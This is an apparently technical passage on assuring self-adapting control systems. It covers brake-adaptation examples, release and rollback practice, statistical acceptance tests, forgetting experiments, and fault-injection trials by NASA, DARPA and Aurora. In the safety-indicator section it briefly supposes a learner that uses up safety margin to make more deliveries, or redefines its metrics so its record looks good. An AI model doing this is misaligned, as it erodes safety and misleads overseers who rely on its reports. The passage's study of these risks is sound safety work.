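Suppose the delivery vehicle's brakes have dropped to 60% of their normal force. Its learner has compensated by leaving a longer gap and, in ordinary stops, pressing the brakes 1.67 times as hard. A technician at the depot then fits new brake pads. If the vehicle keeps what it learned with the weakened brakes, a gentle stop meant to slow it at 2 metres per second squared will slow it at 3.3, which might topple a tall load.

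It makes sense to keep a learned change if the condition that caused it will last, such as a heavier body after a refit. If a technician has repaired the fault, or nobody can tell what the learner was responding to, the operator should discard the change. Sharing a change with the fleet is harder to justify. If one vehicle has adapted to faulty brakes, the others probably have sound ones, though they may still benefit from the record of the fault. If the brake pads came from a bad batch, every vehicle with those pads needs a brake test rather than the parameters the first vehicle learned.

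### How much checking a change needs

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts adaptations into four types by their effect on the safety case (an assurance case about safety). The table applies these types to the delivery vehicle.

| Type | Example | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0: does not affect safety functions | Learning a customer's accent | The change cannot interfere with driving |
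| I: chooses among options already shown to be safe everywhere | Choosing one of ten gaps, all adequate for the weakest brakes covered | Every option is safe, and the vehicle can choose no others |
| II: chooses among options that are safe only in stated conditions | Using a 12-metre gap after a test shows full braking force | The conditions hold now, and the vehicle can cope if they stop holding |
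| III: creates new options during operation | Retraining the neural network that controls the brakes | The vehicle's own checks are suitable, and it responds when safety measurements worsen |

The type of a change does not depend on whether the system learns. A learning system that picks from ten proven settings makes Type I changes, and at worst it picks an inefficient one. If a guard works for every possible command, the changes behind it become Type 0. Engineers should therefore try to redesign a Type III change as a simpler type before trying to assure it.

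Diemert and Weber illustrate Type III with a water heater whose output must not exceed 90°C for more than two seconds. The heater retrains its neural network, tests the new version in a set of simulations and installs it if the tests pass. It then measures how long the water stays within 5% of the limit, and resets the controller if the total exceeds, for example, 60 seconds in an hour. The simulations may miss a dangerous case, so some uncertainty remains after every change. Diemert and Weber have tried their scheme only on this example, and they say it needs more validation.

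### From candidate to release

Before accepting a change, engineers first freeze it. They copy the learned parameters, stop the copy from learning, and store it with the software version, the data it learned from and the condition of the brakes at the time. Otherwise the version they test may differ from the version they install.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier built for the US Navy with this separation. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set replaces the reserved one only if it meets the safety and performance standards and a human supervisor approves, though operators can switch off the approval requirement. The reserved set must also be failing the standards or, if the operators have chosen to maximise performance, be performing worse than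 the active set. This last condition avoids risking a change that brings no benefit.

The system was tested on images of rotated digits, not on ships. When the images changed slowly, retraining extended the range of angles the system could handle, but it made little difference when they changed quickly. Live images have no labels, so the system could not measure its accuracy in use and had to rely on confidence scores that correlated with accuracy. An acceptance check in the field has the same problem whenever the correct answer is unavailable.

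The next step is to list the safety claims that the change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes linking each claim to the models and test results that support it. After a change, an impact analysis marks each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, prioritising them by the effort required and their importance to safety. Software can automatically rerun proofs that need little computation, while people review the claims that matter most to safety. The paper implements only the part of the framework that works before deployment.

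*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) suggests that engineers need only test the changed parameters and run regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. This saves effort when a parameter, such as the length of the gap, has a limited effect. But retraining a neural network may change every weight, and it is hard to tell which claims each weight affects. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that changes are easier to audit when made outside the model's weights, for example in a small add-on module.

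Engineers should then rerun the affected checks on the policy (the rule that chooses the vehicle's actions), the monitor and the backup together, because Terrosi and colleagues found that changing the learner can make its monitor less effective. Zhou and colleagues add that the logs must record both the commands the policy proposed and those the vehicle carried out. If the guard corrected the policy 50 times in 1,000 safe stops, the record of safe stops overstates how safe the policy is without the guard.

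A change that passes these checks still needs separate decisions about where and when to use it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish acceptance, which makes the change the starting point for later learning, from release, which permits physical operation under stated conditions. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add that releasing a policy does not activate it on a robot. The depot might accept a braking change on Monday, release it for one empty yard at walking pace, and install it on one parked vehicle. Whether a regulator has approved such changes in advance is a separate question.

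### Rolling back on a changed plant

Software engineers usually deal with a bad update by restoring the previous version. Zhou and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier policy on a physical machine cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

Suppose the vehicle's brakes are still at 60% of their normal force and the new braking policy turns out to jolt the cargo, so the operator restores last month's software, including the guard that acts at 12 metres. That software was safe last month, but with the weakened brakes the vehicle would hit a parked lorry at 6.3 metres per second, as calculated earlier. The evidence for the old version applies to a vehicle with normal braking force, so restoring that version is an untested change.

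As with a restart, it is safer to restore the old policy but keep the guard's current limits. If the old monitor or backup was part of the tested combination, the operator has to restore that too and check that it works with the weakened brakes. Each stored version should list the physical conditions it needs, such as a minimum braking force, and the vehicle should test those conditions before using that version again. If no stored version fits its present condition, the vehicle should stay parked or move only at a speed its remaining brakes are known to handle.

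Timing also matters, because a vehicle that switches versions during a hard stop may hand over in a state that the old controller cannot manage. The delivery vehicle can wait until it has parked, but an aircraft needs an argument that the restored controller can take over in flight.

### Statistical tests that can refuse every candidate

A statistical test can use records made under the current policy to estimate how a candidate policy would behave. Zhou and colleagues describe two approaches. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the probability of accepting a policy that performs below a chosen threshold. Seldonian algorithms, from 2019, test whether a candidate meets constraints on its behaviour and can return no solution if the evidence is insufficient.

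Suppose the current policy chooses at random to brake early at 80% of stops and late at 20%, and the candidate would do each half the time. The records contain too few late stops to represent the candidate, so the test gives each late stop a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each early stop a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average estimates how often the candidate would jolt the cargo, without anyone trying it. This works only if the current policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

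The estimate could be low by luck, so the test adds a margin. With n independent stops and weighted results between 0 and b, the true jolt rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

estimate + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For b = 2.5, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 stops, the margin is 9.7 percentage points. If the estimated jolt rate is 2%, the upper limit is 11.7%, so the candidate fails when the permitted rate is 5%. It would pass with the same estimate from about 10,400 stops. Tighter formulas exist, but long sequences of decisions remain difficult because the weights multiply. Ten consecutive choices with a weight of 2.5 would give one record a weight of about 9,500.

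A Seldonian algorithm typically uses part of the data to choose a candidate and keeps the rest for this test. Testing on the same data would favour a candidate that happened to look good on them. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no solution. The probability that it returns a solution that breaks the constraint is at most δ.

Returning no solution does not mean that the current policy is safe. If the brakes have weakened, the vehicle needs a fallback such as a lower speed. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a new policy's improvement over an unsafe one is not enough to justify accepting it.

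Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a learner submits 20 unsafe candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming independent tests. Engineers can allow for this by dividing the 5% among the attempts, which leaves 0.25% for each. If the learner uses the test results to design its next candidate, engineers also need fresh test data or a correction for the reuse.

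Drift is the test's most serious weakness for a machine that has met an unforeseen event, because the test assumes that future stops will resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the candidate's estimated jolt rate is 1% over 9,400 stops with sound brakes, and 9% over the 1,000 stops since the brakes weakened. The combined estimate is 1.8% and its upper limit is 4.8%, so the candidate passes a 5% limit even though its estimated rate since the brakes weakened is almost twice that.

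Using only the last 1,000 stops would avoid this mistake, but the margin alone would then be 9.7 points, so even a perfect candidate would fail. Engineers might extrapolate a gradual change, such as tyre wear, but a sudden fault has no earlier trend to use. In the hours after such a fault, the test will often either rely on misleading data or reject every candidate.

### Reducing forgetting does not ensure safety

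A learner that adapts to new conditions can lose skills it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters after a repair, because the vehicle needs its old braking skills again. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) found that a learner that forgets less does not reliably stay safer.

In one of their simulations, a four-legged robot called Ant had to run as far as it could without exceeding 2.62 metres per second. After every million time steps, the experimenters removed its two front or two back legs, or restored them. They measured forgetting as the drop in reward when the robot returned to an earlier condition, divided by the range of rewards. The safety cost rose whenever the robot exceeded the speed limit. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the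 cost.

| Training method | Forgetting | Safety cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 | 3,282 |
| Protect weights that mattered in earlier conditions | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 | 3,645 |
| Protect mainly the weights linked to safe behaviour | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 | 3,740 |
| Protect weights and subtract the safety cost from the reward | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 | 2,690 |

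Protecting the important weights cut forgetting by almost two-thirds, but the average safety cost rose by 20%. The costs varied so much between runs that the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that less forgetting made the robot safer. The robot's goal in this test was to run fast, and the hazard was running too fast, so a robot that remembered how to run well had more opportunity to break the speed limit. Subtracting the safety cost from the reward greatly reduced violations, even though this robot forgot more than the others.

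In a similar test with a two-legged robot, protecting weights left forgetting unchanged at 0.242 and reduced the average cost from 7,368 to 6,423. In a third test, a robot arm had to push buttons and close drawers without tipping a coffee mug. Protecting weights reduced forgetting from 0.440 to 0.366, while the average cost rose from about 112,000 to 130,000, with even wider variation between runs.

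The arm also showed how much safety can reduce performance. A method that limits expected safety costs at each update completed 85% of its tasks, but its violations rose sharply when the task changed, even when it encountered the same task a second time. The method in the last row of the table avoided these spikes and had a total cost about 64% lower, but completed only 14% of its tasks.

An acceptance procedure should therefore measure safety separately from skill, in both the old and new conditions, including the first moments after a switch. The experiments may understate the difficulty of an unforeseen event, because the learners knew when their conditions had changed. Safety in the experiments also meant keeping violations low on average, which is unsuitable if a single violation could injure someone.

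### Tying safety indicators to claims

After release, engineers need to know whether the safety argument still describes the vehicle. They can check this with safety indicators, each of which combines a measurement, a threshold and an amount of exposure, such as "no more than one stop in 1,000 needs more than 22 metres". If long stops are more frequent than that, engineers know which claim in the argument to reopen.

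*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects such indicators to a calculation of risk. Its example is again an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. One safety measure disconnects the network when the network can no longer track the centreline. This measure worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its initial estimated success rate is 75%.

In the invented example, operators start letting the aircraft drift further before they disconnect the network, so that the aircraft spends less time on the runway. The safety measure fails in four of the next ten taxi runs, which lowers its estimated success rate to (24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 71%. The same runs raise the estimated probability of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these updates raise the probability of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a risk ratio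 of 1.49.

The aircraft has not left the runway, and its official risk category is still "low". If the operators also delay emergency braking, the calculated risk rises to 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the approved level, and there may still be no accident. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening practical drift. A learning system could also cause it, by learning that the vehicle makes more deliveries when it uses a little more of its safety margin.

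The indicators detect this only if their definitions stay fixed. Denney and Pai continue to count failures against the original requirement, even after the operators relax it. If a learner could redefine a "late" stop whenever it changed its braking, its record would always look good. Their figures also need cautious interpretation because they come from few tests. The fall from 75% to 71% is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, and their software uses only the averages to calculate risk.

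They also define the indicators and the argument as consistent when every measurable claim in the argument has an indicator, and every indicator has a place in the argument that explains why it matters. If engineers revised the delivery vehicle's argument to require a 30-metre gap, but the monitor still sounded an alarm only below 22 metres, the monitor could report no problems while the vehicle repeatedly broke the new requirement. Every release should include a check for this consistency.

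### Updating confidence with subjective logic

An indicator can also change a numerical measure of confidence in a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a method that uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, adding up to 1. After r good observations and s bad ones,

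b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The 2 represents the initial lack of evidence, so uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. The method updates the opinion about a claim, ω, with the opinion from the latest group of observations, ω_I, using the rule

ω′ = ¬ω_I ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_I).

The operator ⊕ combines the evidence, here by adding the counts. The operator ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so an opinion that the indicator is met becomes an opinion that it has been violated. The operator ⊠ then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief in a violation.

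Suppose tests of the delivery vehicle gave 95 good stops and 3 bad ones, so b = 0.95, d = 0.03 and u = 0.02. Two of the next ten stops are bad, so the disbelief for that group is 2/12 = 0.167. Adding the counts gives 103 good stops and 5 bad ones, so belief falls only to 0.936. If the penalty then moves 16.7% of that belief to disbelief, the result is b = 0.78, d = 0.20 and u = 0.02.

Ten good stops in place of that group would have raised belief only from 0.950 to 0.955. After the penalty, the vehicle would need 38 consecutive groups of ten good stops to return to 0.95. This asymmetry is deliberate, since a violation calls for prompt action while a period without violations is weak evidence. But the penalty means that 0.78 is not the probability of a good stop, so engineers should not use it as one in a risk calculation.

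Herd and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving through roadworks, where a neural network had to detect traffic cones. The belief that the detector was working fell when it missed cones and recovered slowly afterwards. The simulator gave the monitor the position of every cone, information a car on a real road would not have. The monitor also counted a camera frame with no cones as a success, so ten frames of empty road would give a belief of 10/12 = 0.83 even though there was nothing to detect.

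After a learned change, the old counts describe an earlier version of the network, so the opinion should become less certain. Herd and colleagues suggest increasing uncertainty as evidence ages. A change to the network would justify a larger, more sudden increase, but the method has no rule for how large that increase should be.

### Lifelong certification and the problem of exposure

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing a single approval with a list of permitted uses and contexts that engineers and regulators keep revising. Its example is a delivery drone that must land immediately if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a ground robot. Buildings make a lost connection more likely in a city, so the drone might be allowed in a suburb but not in a city centre. If its designers then enable it to land on roofs,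 the list might expand to include city centres.

The process has three stages, and a system can return to an earlier one. Early testing uses models and controlled settings. Transitional testing places the system in difficult real conditions under close supervision to find where it fails. Confirmatory testing monitors the system in its permitted uses, with less supervision as evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration first allows limited use of a drug, then widens it after further studies.

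A one-time approval can become outdated because the system and its surroundings will both change. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) proposes giving a system more autonomy as it proves reliable and taking some away when concerns arise. Zheng and colleagues want the assurance case to show which evidence each claim depends on, so that engineers can re-establish the case after a change. They would also count human interventions as evidence about the system's limits.

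Lifelong certification is still a research proposal. Levy (2026) reports in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* that the University of Texas at Austin is leading a project with five other universities to work on its foundations. The researchers plan to explore it in shipboard firefighting and underwater mine clearance. They are studying how safety guarantees weaken outside tested conditions, which they would need to understand before anyone could decide how far to expand what a system is permitted to do.

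A serious objection is that a machine may have had no incidents because it has met few dangers. Suppose the delivery vehicle makes 1,000 trips with weak brakes and no collision, but only ten trips require a hard stop. This record supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of trips end in a collision, but only that at most 26% of trips requiring a hard stop do. A regulator who considered only the rate per trip might allow the vehicle into busier streets, where hard stops are common.

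Engineers can reduce this problem by counting the situations that test a claim rather than hours or trips. For the braking claim, these are hard stops, grouped by braking force and road surface. For the cone detector, they are frames that contain cones. Engineers can also create more of these situations, as in transitional testing. They should widen the permitted uses only where the vehicle has encountered enough of these situations, and they should not count a stop as a success for the learner if the guard or a person intervened.

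This kind of counting works for dangers that recur and that engineers can recognise. When an unforeseen event happens for the first time, the count is zero, however many years the vehicle has driven. Lifelong certification can restrict the vehicle afterwards and help the rest of the fleet prepare, but the first vehicle to meet the event has only the protection its designers built in beforehand.

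## Testing with failures the designers did not choose

No vehicle can have a record of handling events that have never happened, so engineers cause failures on purpose and observe how the learner responds. However, somebody has already foreseen any failure written into a test plan. If the delivery vehicle's engineers reduce its brakes to 60% of normal force and the learner adjusts, they have shown that it can estimate a parameter they had already included in its model. They have learned little about how it would handle brakes that grip on only one side.

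Published trials often test only failures that the designers chose. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes lake tests with two conditions, normal navigation and a fault in the lower rudder. One aim was to confirm that the software would recognise that fault.

In *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024), researchers halved the output of a small boat's left thruster after its first large turn. The typical heading error was 27.7 degrees with a simple fixed controller, 17.6 with an adaptive controller, and 17.5 with a better fixed controller, so the improvement did not require learning. Tests of a learning system should therefore put a good fixed controller through the same failure.

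### Making failures harder to predict

A partial solution is for a separate team to choose the failures and keep them secret until the run begins. The team should know how the learner works so it can look for weak points. If the delivery vehicle's learner can adjust only its estimate of total braking force, a good tester would try a brake fault that pulls the vehicle to one side. Once the developers have seen that failure, they will probably tune the learner to handle it, so the testers need to keep others in reserve. The testers are still limited to failures they can imagine and create safely.

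Developers can also train the learner on some types of fault and test it on others. For example, they can train it on weak brakes and test it on a stuck steering joint. This is closer to a surprise than training at 50% and 70% braking force and testing at 60%, which changes only the size of the fault. Shojaei's spacecraft controller recovered much less often from faults outside its training range.

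*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) suggests one reason for such drops. Methods that adjust a robot's control directly often rely on the damaged robot behaving much like the simulation made before the damage. Methods that build a new model of the robot's body can handle larger changes but need more data. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes a third approach, in which a damaged robot finds a new way to move by trial and error, guided by a map of thousands of behaviours computed in advance. Designers then don't have to list every type of damage, but on a moving vehicle each trial could cause an accident.

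Held-out faults provide less evidence than the number of runs suggests. If the delivery vehicle passes 1,000 runs on each of four held-out types, it has passed 4,000 runs but been tested on only four new types of fault. A learner that could handle only half of all new types would still have about a 6% chance of handling all four, assuming the testers picked them at random.

Testing random combinations of faults helps find interactions that nobody would think to test. A computer can choose the faults, their severity, when they start and what the vehicle is doing at the time. Twenty faults at five levels of severity give 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples. By the zero-failure rule, testing 300 randomly chosen triples without a failure supports a claim that at most about 1% of the triples, or about 1,425, are dangerous. The claim applies only to the listed faults, and the dangerous combinations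 may be more common on the road than in the random sample.

Whichever faults they use, testers should measure performance while the system is adapting as well as afterwards. If the vehicle overshoots its first stop after a fault by 6 metres and makes the next 99 stops perfectly, its average overshoot is 6 centimetres, but the first stop could have killed someone. Testers should therefore record the largest error, the time spent outside the limits and the time taken to recover. They should also start some faults in the middle of a hard stop, when the learner has the least time to adjust.

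### NASA's flights with injected failures

In 2006 NASA tested neural networks that adjusted the controls of a piloted aircraft in flight. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the flights. The aircraft was the NF-15B, a modified fighter with canards (small movable wings ahead of the main ones). A fixed controller was designed to make it respond like a reference model, and three networks added corrections for roll, pitch and yaw. The networks learned from the remaining error, without any information about what had failed.

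The flight control system had four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a research computer with no backup. If that computer failed, it might send a large false command, so the engineers put a guard called a floating limiter in the redundant flight computers.

The floating limiter is a window around the learner's command that slowly moves to stay centred on it. Suppose the window extends 2 degrees either side of its centre, which can move by 1 degree per second. A correction that flickers by 1 degree passes through unchanged, however fast it is. A correction that grows by half a degree per second can reach 10 degrees after 20 seconds, because the window keeps up with it. If the command suddenly jumps to 10 degrees, the limiter allows 2 degrees at once and then 1 degree per second. If the command stays at the edge for a quarter of a second, the limiter disconnects the learner, by which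 time it has let through only 2.25 degrees. Exceeding a separate outer limit disconnects the learner immediately.

This suits a damaged aircraft, which may need a large, steady correction to fly straight. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a runaway pitch command with and without the limiter. An earlier monitor disconnected the networks at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. With the floating limiter, the peak was about 2.3 g. To check the loads on the structure, they simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, starting the runaway half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs.

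These tests are good evidence that the limiter could stop a runaway, but its settings depended on the planned failure. In the later software that Larson and colleagues describe, engineers separately set how fast the window could move for each type and size of failure. In pitch, it could move 60 times faster after a tail surface locked 2 or 4 degrees out of position than before any failure. An aircraft with an unforeseen failure would have no matching settings.

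### Which failures NASA flew

For the first type of failure, the engineers locked the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. They set it either at trim, its normal position for level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from trim. With one side locked, pulling the stick back also made the aircraft roll.

The second type changed how the canards responded to the angle of the oncoming air, which made the aircraft less stable. The response was multiplied by 1 in normal flight and by −0.5 at the most severe setting in these flights, so the canards moved half as far as normal and in the wrong direction.

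The cockpit controls allowed about 450 configurations, but the team tested only a small subset. Selecting a failure and switching on the networks could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved each selection. The team began with mild failures and avoided large ones, because disconnecting the networks during a large failure might have jolted the aircraft too much. These precautions were a sensible way to protect the crew, but everyone knew in advance which failure would be tested.

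Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 fall in Level 1, the best of three bands. The project aimed to show that learning could improve the rating of an aircraft with a failure by one band. The pilots also rated pilot-induced oscillation from 1 (none) to 6. This oscillation occurs when the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging.

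Without a failure, both pilots rated formation flying between 1.5 and 3. The table shows their ratings with a failure, first with learning off and then on. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately in some tests with learning on.

| Failure | Pilot | Moving into position | Holding position | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked at trim | A | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4, later 3 |
| Locked at trim | B | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 pitch, 7 roll | 4 → 2 pitch, 4 roll |
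| Locked 2 degrees off | A | 2 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| Locked 2 degrees off | B | 4 → 3 | 3 → 4 pitch, 7 roll | 2 → 2 pitch, 5 roll |
| Locked 4 degrees off | A | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Locked 4 degrees off | B | 4 → 4 | 3 → 4 pitch, 4 roll | 2 → 2 pitch, 2 roll |
| Canards at −0.5 | A | 2.5 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 1 |
| Canards at −0.5 | B | 3 → 4 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 3 moving, 1 holding |

Learning improved some ratings, but it made pilot B's roll ratings much worse when the stabilator was locked at trim or 2 degrees off. A rating of 7 means the pilot cannot perform the task adequately with a tolerable workload.

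The pilots also followed another aircraft through a 3 g turn, keeping a gun sight on it. The results with a locked stabilator were again mixed.

| Failure | Pilot | Moving onto the target | Holding the target | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked at trim | A | 5 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Locked at trim | B, pitch | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 to 5 | 2 → 5 |
| Locked at trim | B, roll | 6 → 6 | 5 → 4.5 | 2 → 1 |
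| Locked 2 degrees off | B, pitch | 2 → 5 | 2.5 → 6 | 2 → 4 |
| Locked 2 degrees off | B, roll | 5 → 6 | 3 → 6 | 2 → 2 |
| Locked 4 degrees off | A | 5 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 4 |

In the last case, pilot A also flew some manoeuvres to train the networks before the task. The ratings for moving onto and holding the target then improved to 3, but the oscillation rating stayed at 4. With the canard failure, pilot A rated the turning task better on every measure when learning was on. Pilot B found pitch slightly better and roll worse.

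### The pilots were learning too

On pilot A's first flight with the stabilator locked at trim, the pilot rated formation flying 6, 5 and 4 with learning off. A fault in a control channel ended that flight before the pilot could try it with learning on. On a later flight with the same failure and learning still off, the pilot's ratings improved to 3, 3 and 3. Anyone comparing the first flight with a later one that used the networks would have attributed to the networks an improvement that came mainly from practice.

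Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not already flown the smaller failures. Testers of a driverless vehicle have a similar problem if its learning system keeps what it learned from one run to the next. They should reset the system before each surprise, and test separately whether earlier experience helps or harms.

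The networks adapted slowly enough for a pilot to notice. With the stabilator locked at trim, pilot A's oscillation rating was at first worse with the networks on than with them off, then improved to match the networks-off rating. Pilot A reported a clear improvement after about 30 seconds of formation flying, when the network's weights had also changed noticeably. A rating given only at the end would not have shown the initial difference.

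### Why learning made roll worse

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced pilot B's roll oscillation to a weight in the pitch network that fed roll motion into the pitch controls. The weight reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft but also made the roll response abnormal. In a mathematical model of the aircraft, they found that changing one weight in the roll network would have restored a normal response.

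The roll network did not make this change because its errors stayed inside the dead zone. Engineers had set the dead zones 20% wider than the errors in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres without failures. This width prevented the networks from correcting an oscillation that the pilot could feel. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the correction but might have made the system too sensitive in normal flight.

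Learning produced some of the intended improvement. In one test, it reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30%, and pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish. But Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the behaviour was not always consistent. Bomben and colleagues report that the system needed a lot of tuning, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The canard failures were also milder than the simulation had predicted, so learning had less to correct.

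Later flights tested more severe canard failures. Bosworth reports the results for a multiplier of −1.5 in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. With learning off, the pitch control loop would have become unstable if its gain had fallen by about 18%. Learning increased this margin to about 44%.

But the weights kept changing. Repeating a test manoeuvre raised the gain further, which reduced the margin against fast oscillations and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. A test that stopped as soon as the aircraft flew well would have missed this too, so testers should continue the test after the learner appears to have recovered.

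### Why the loads model stayed on the ground

A correction can overload an aircraft's structure even when it keeps the aircraft level and the flight path looks normal. When the left stabilator locked 4 degrees off, the right one moved an extra 3 degrees to control pitch, and each aileron moved more than 5.5 degrees to stop the roll. Such unusual combinations of control-surface positions could put large forces on parts of the airframe.

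Engineers tried to run a NASA model on board the aircraft as a safety monitor. The model predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that more memory would not have solved the problem, because neither the model nor its input data was accurate enough. Engineers also kept adjusting the model's limits after comparing its predictions with flight measurements. If the model had run on board, each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting the flight control software.

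The team instead flew only where the model predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit, and engineers used the model to monitor the flights from the control room. Most measured loads stayed below 70%, but a few on the ailerons reached 84%. The flights therefore do not show that the aircraft could protect its own structure after an unexpected failure.

### DARPA's attempt at independent surprises

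The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included separate testers in its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme. DARPA announced in *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021) that the programme aimed to help machines adapt their control to unexpected events and report what had changed to their operators. The programme also covered field modifications, such as adding a heavy antenna to a truck.

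DARPA's call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), outlined 48 months of work in three phases, with up to $24 million for the teams developing the learning controllers. The work would start with a small tracked Army robot and move on to larger vehicles. A government team would run the tests and develop the "hindrances", such as uneven loads, poor footing, weaker actuators and lost sensors. The team could also change the robot's weight and balance during a run by draining a water tank on top of it.

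This tests surprise better than letting developers choose the faults themselves. DARPA would give developers the dimensions of the course and limits on its terrain before the practice exercises, but would withhold them for the test at the end of each phase. Scores in the first phase would depend on how long each trial took and how often the robot failed or turned over, and speed of learning was a key measure. However, the call listed possible types of hindrance, so developers could prepare for every type even though they might not know which one was coming or when.

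*MAGIC-VFM* (2024) reports one team's results from exercises at Sandia National Laboratories in 2023. On one course, the organisers weakened the robot's tracks as it drove between narrow walls and gave the controller no information about the change. Across four exercises, each run four times, errors in following the intended speed and turning rate fell by 19% to 64%. The researchers describe the period of adaptation as very short but do not give its duration.

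With the controller on, the robot also drove the narrow course about 2.5 times more slowly, because the software prioritized safety. Slower motion is easier to follow and leaves more time to avoid a wall. The researchers also compared the robot's motion with the driver's joystick command when the controller was off, but with the software's planned motion when it was on. The percentages therefore measure the effect of the whole system, including its cautious planner, and not just the effect of learning.

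Another team, from the contractor Peraton (2025), tested damaged ground robots in 2023 and a crane on a moving platform at Sandia in June 2025. The crane had to lower a mock missile into a silo. Peraton reports that its controller exceeded every target for the exercise, but gives neither the targets nor the scores. In *Adaptive Control with AI*, Ashoka University's announcement of a talk on the project, the team reports surviving disturbances four times stronger than anticipated. This is useful evidence of margin, but the designers had anticipated this type of disturbance, and only its strength was unexpected.

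DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes a robot with damaged treads that positioned its body like a sail so that the wind helped it up a slope. DARPA called such behaviours "pleasant surprises". They are also a warning for a safety assessor, because a controller that can find a helpful action nobody predicted may also find a harmful one.

### The boat trials

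Aurora Flight Sciences, a subsidiary of Boeing, worked with two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a system called FALCON. The company reported moving from 1.5-metre boats to a 5-metre one (Aurora Flight Sciences, 2024). In a late 2025 demonstration, the team paired a small boat with a larger one to imitate two ships exchanging supplies at sea. The boat had to hold its position despite wind, thruster failures and a simulated Venturi effect, in which water flowing between two hulls pulls them together.

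The team compared manual control with two uses of FALCON. In AI-assisted mode, a person steered while the software compensated for disturbances. In AI-guided mode, the person set the speed and position and the software steered. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Demonstrates AI Enabled Control Systems for Enhanced Maritime Safety* (2026) gives the time spent in the safe zone, and a second report from the same publication gives the recovery time for AI-assisted mode.

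| Mode | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% |

In an hour-long transfer, these percentages would mean 22 minutes outside the safe zone under manual control, 11 with AI assistance and just under 4 with AI guidance. This is a large improvement, but Aurora Flight Sciences doesn't say how many runs the demonstration included. An average of 94% of time inside the zone could come from ten similar runs, or from nine perfect runs and one in which the boat spent 60% of its time outside. The second case would concern a safety assessor much more. Reductions in average recovery time also don't show how far the boat strayed or how long its worst recovery took.

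Aurora's account doesn't say who chose the disturbances either. IEN, an industrial news outlet, listed the same three types when it reported the team's plans for the larger boat, so the team knew the types in advance. IEN also reported that Sandia was supporting the test events and offering opportunities to collaborate on defining the tests and metrics. Such cooperation helps make a trial safe and relevant, but it also makes the trial less independent.

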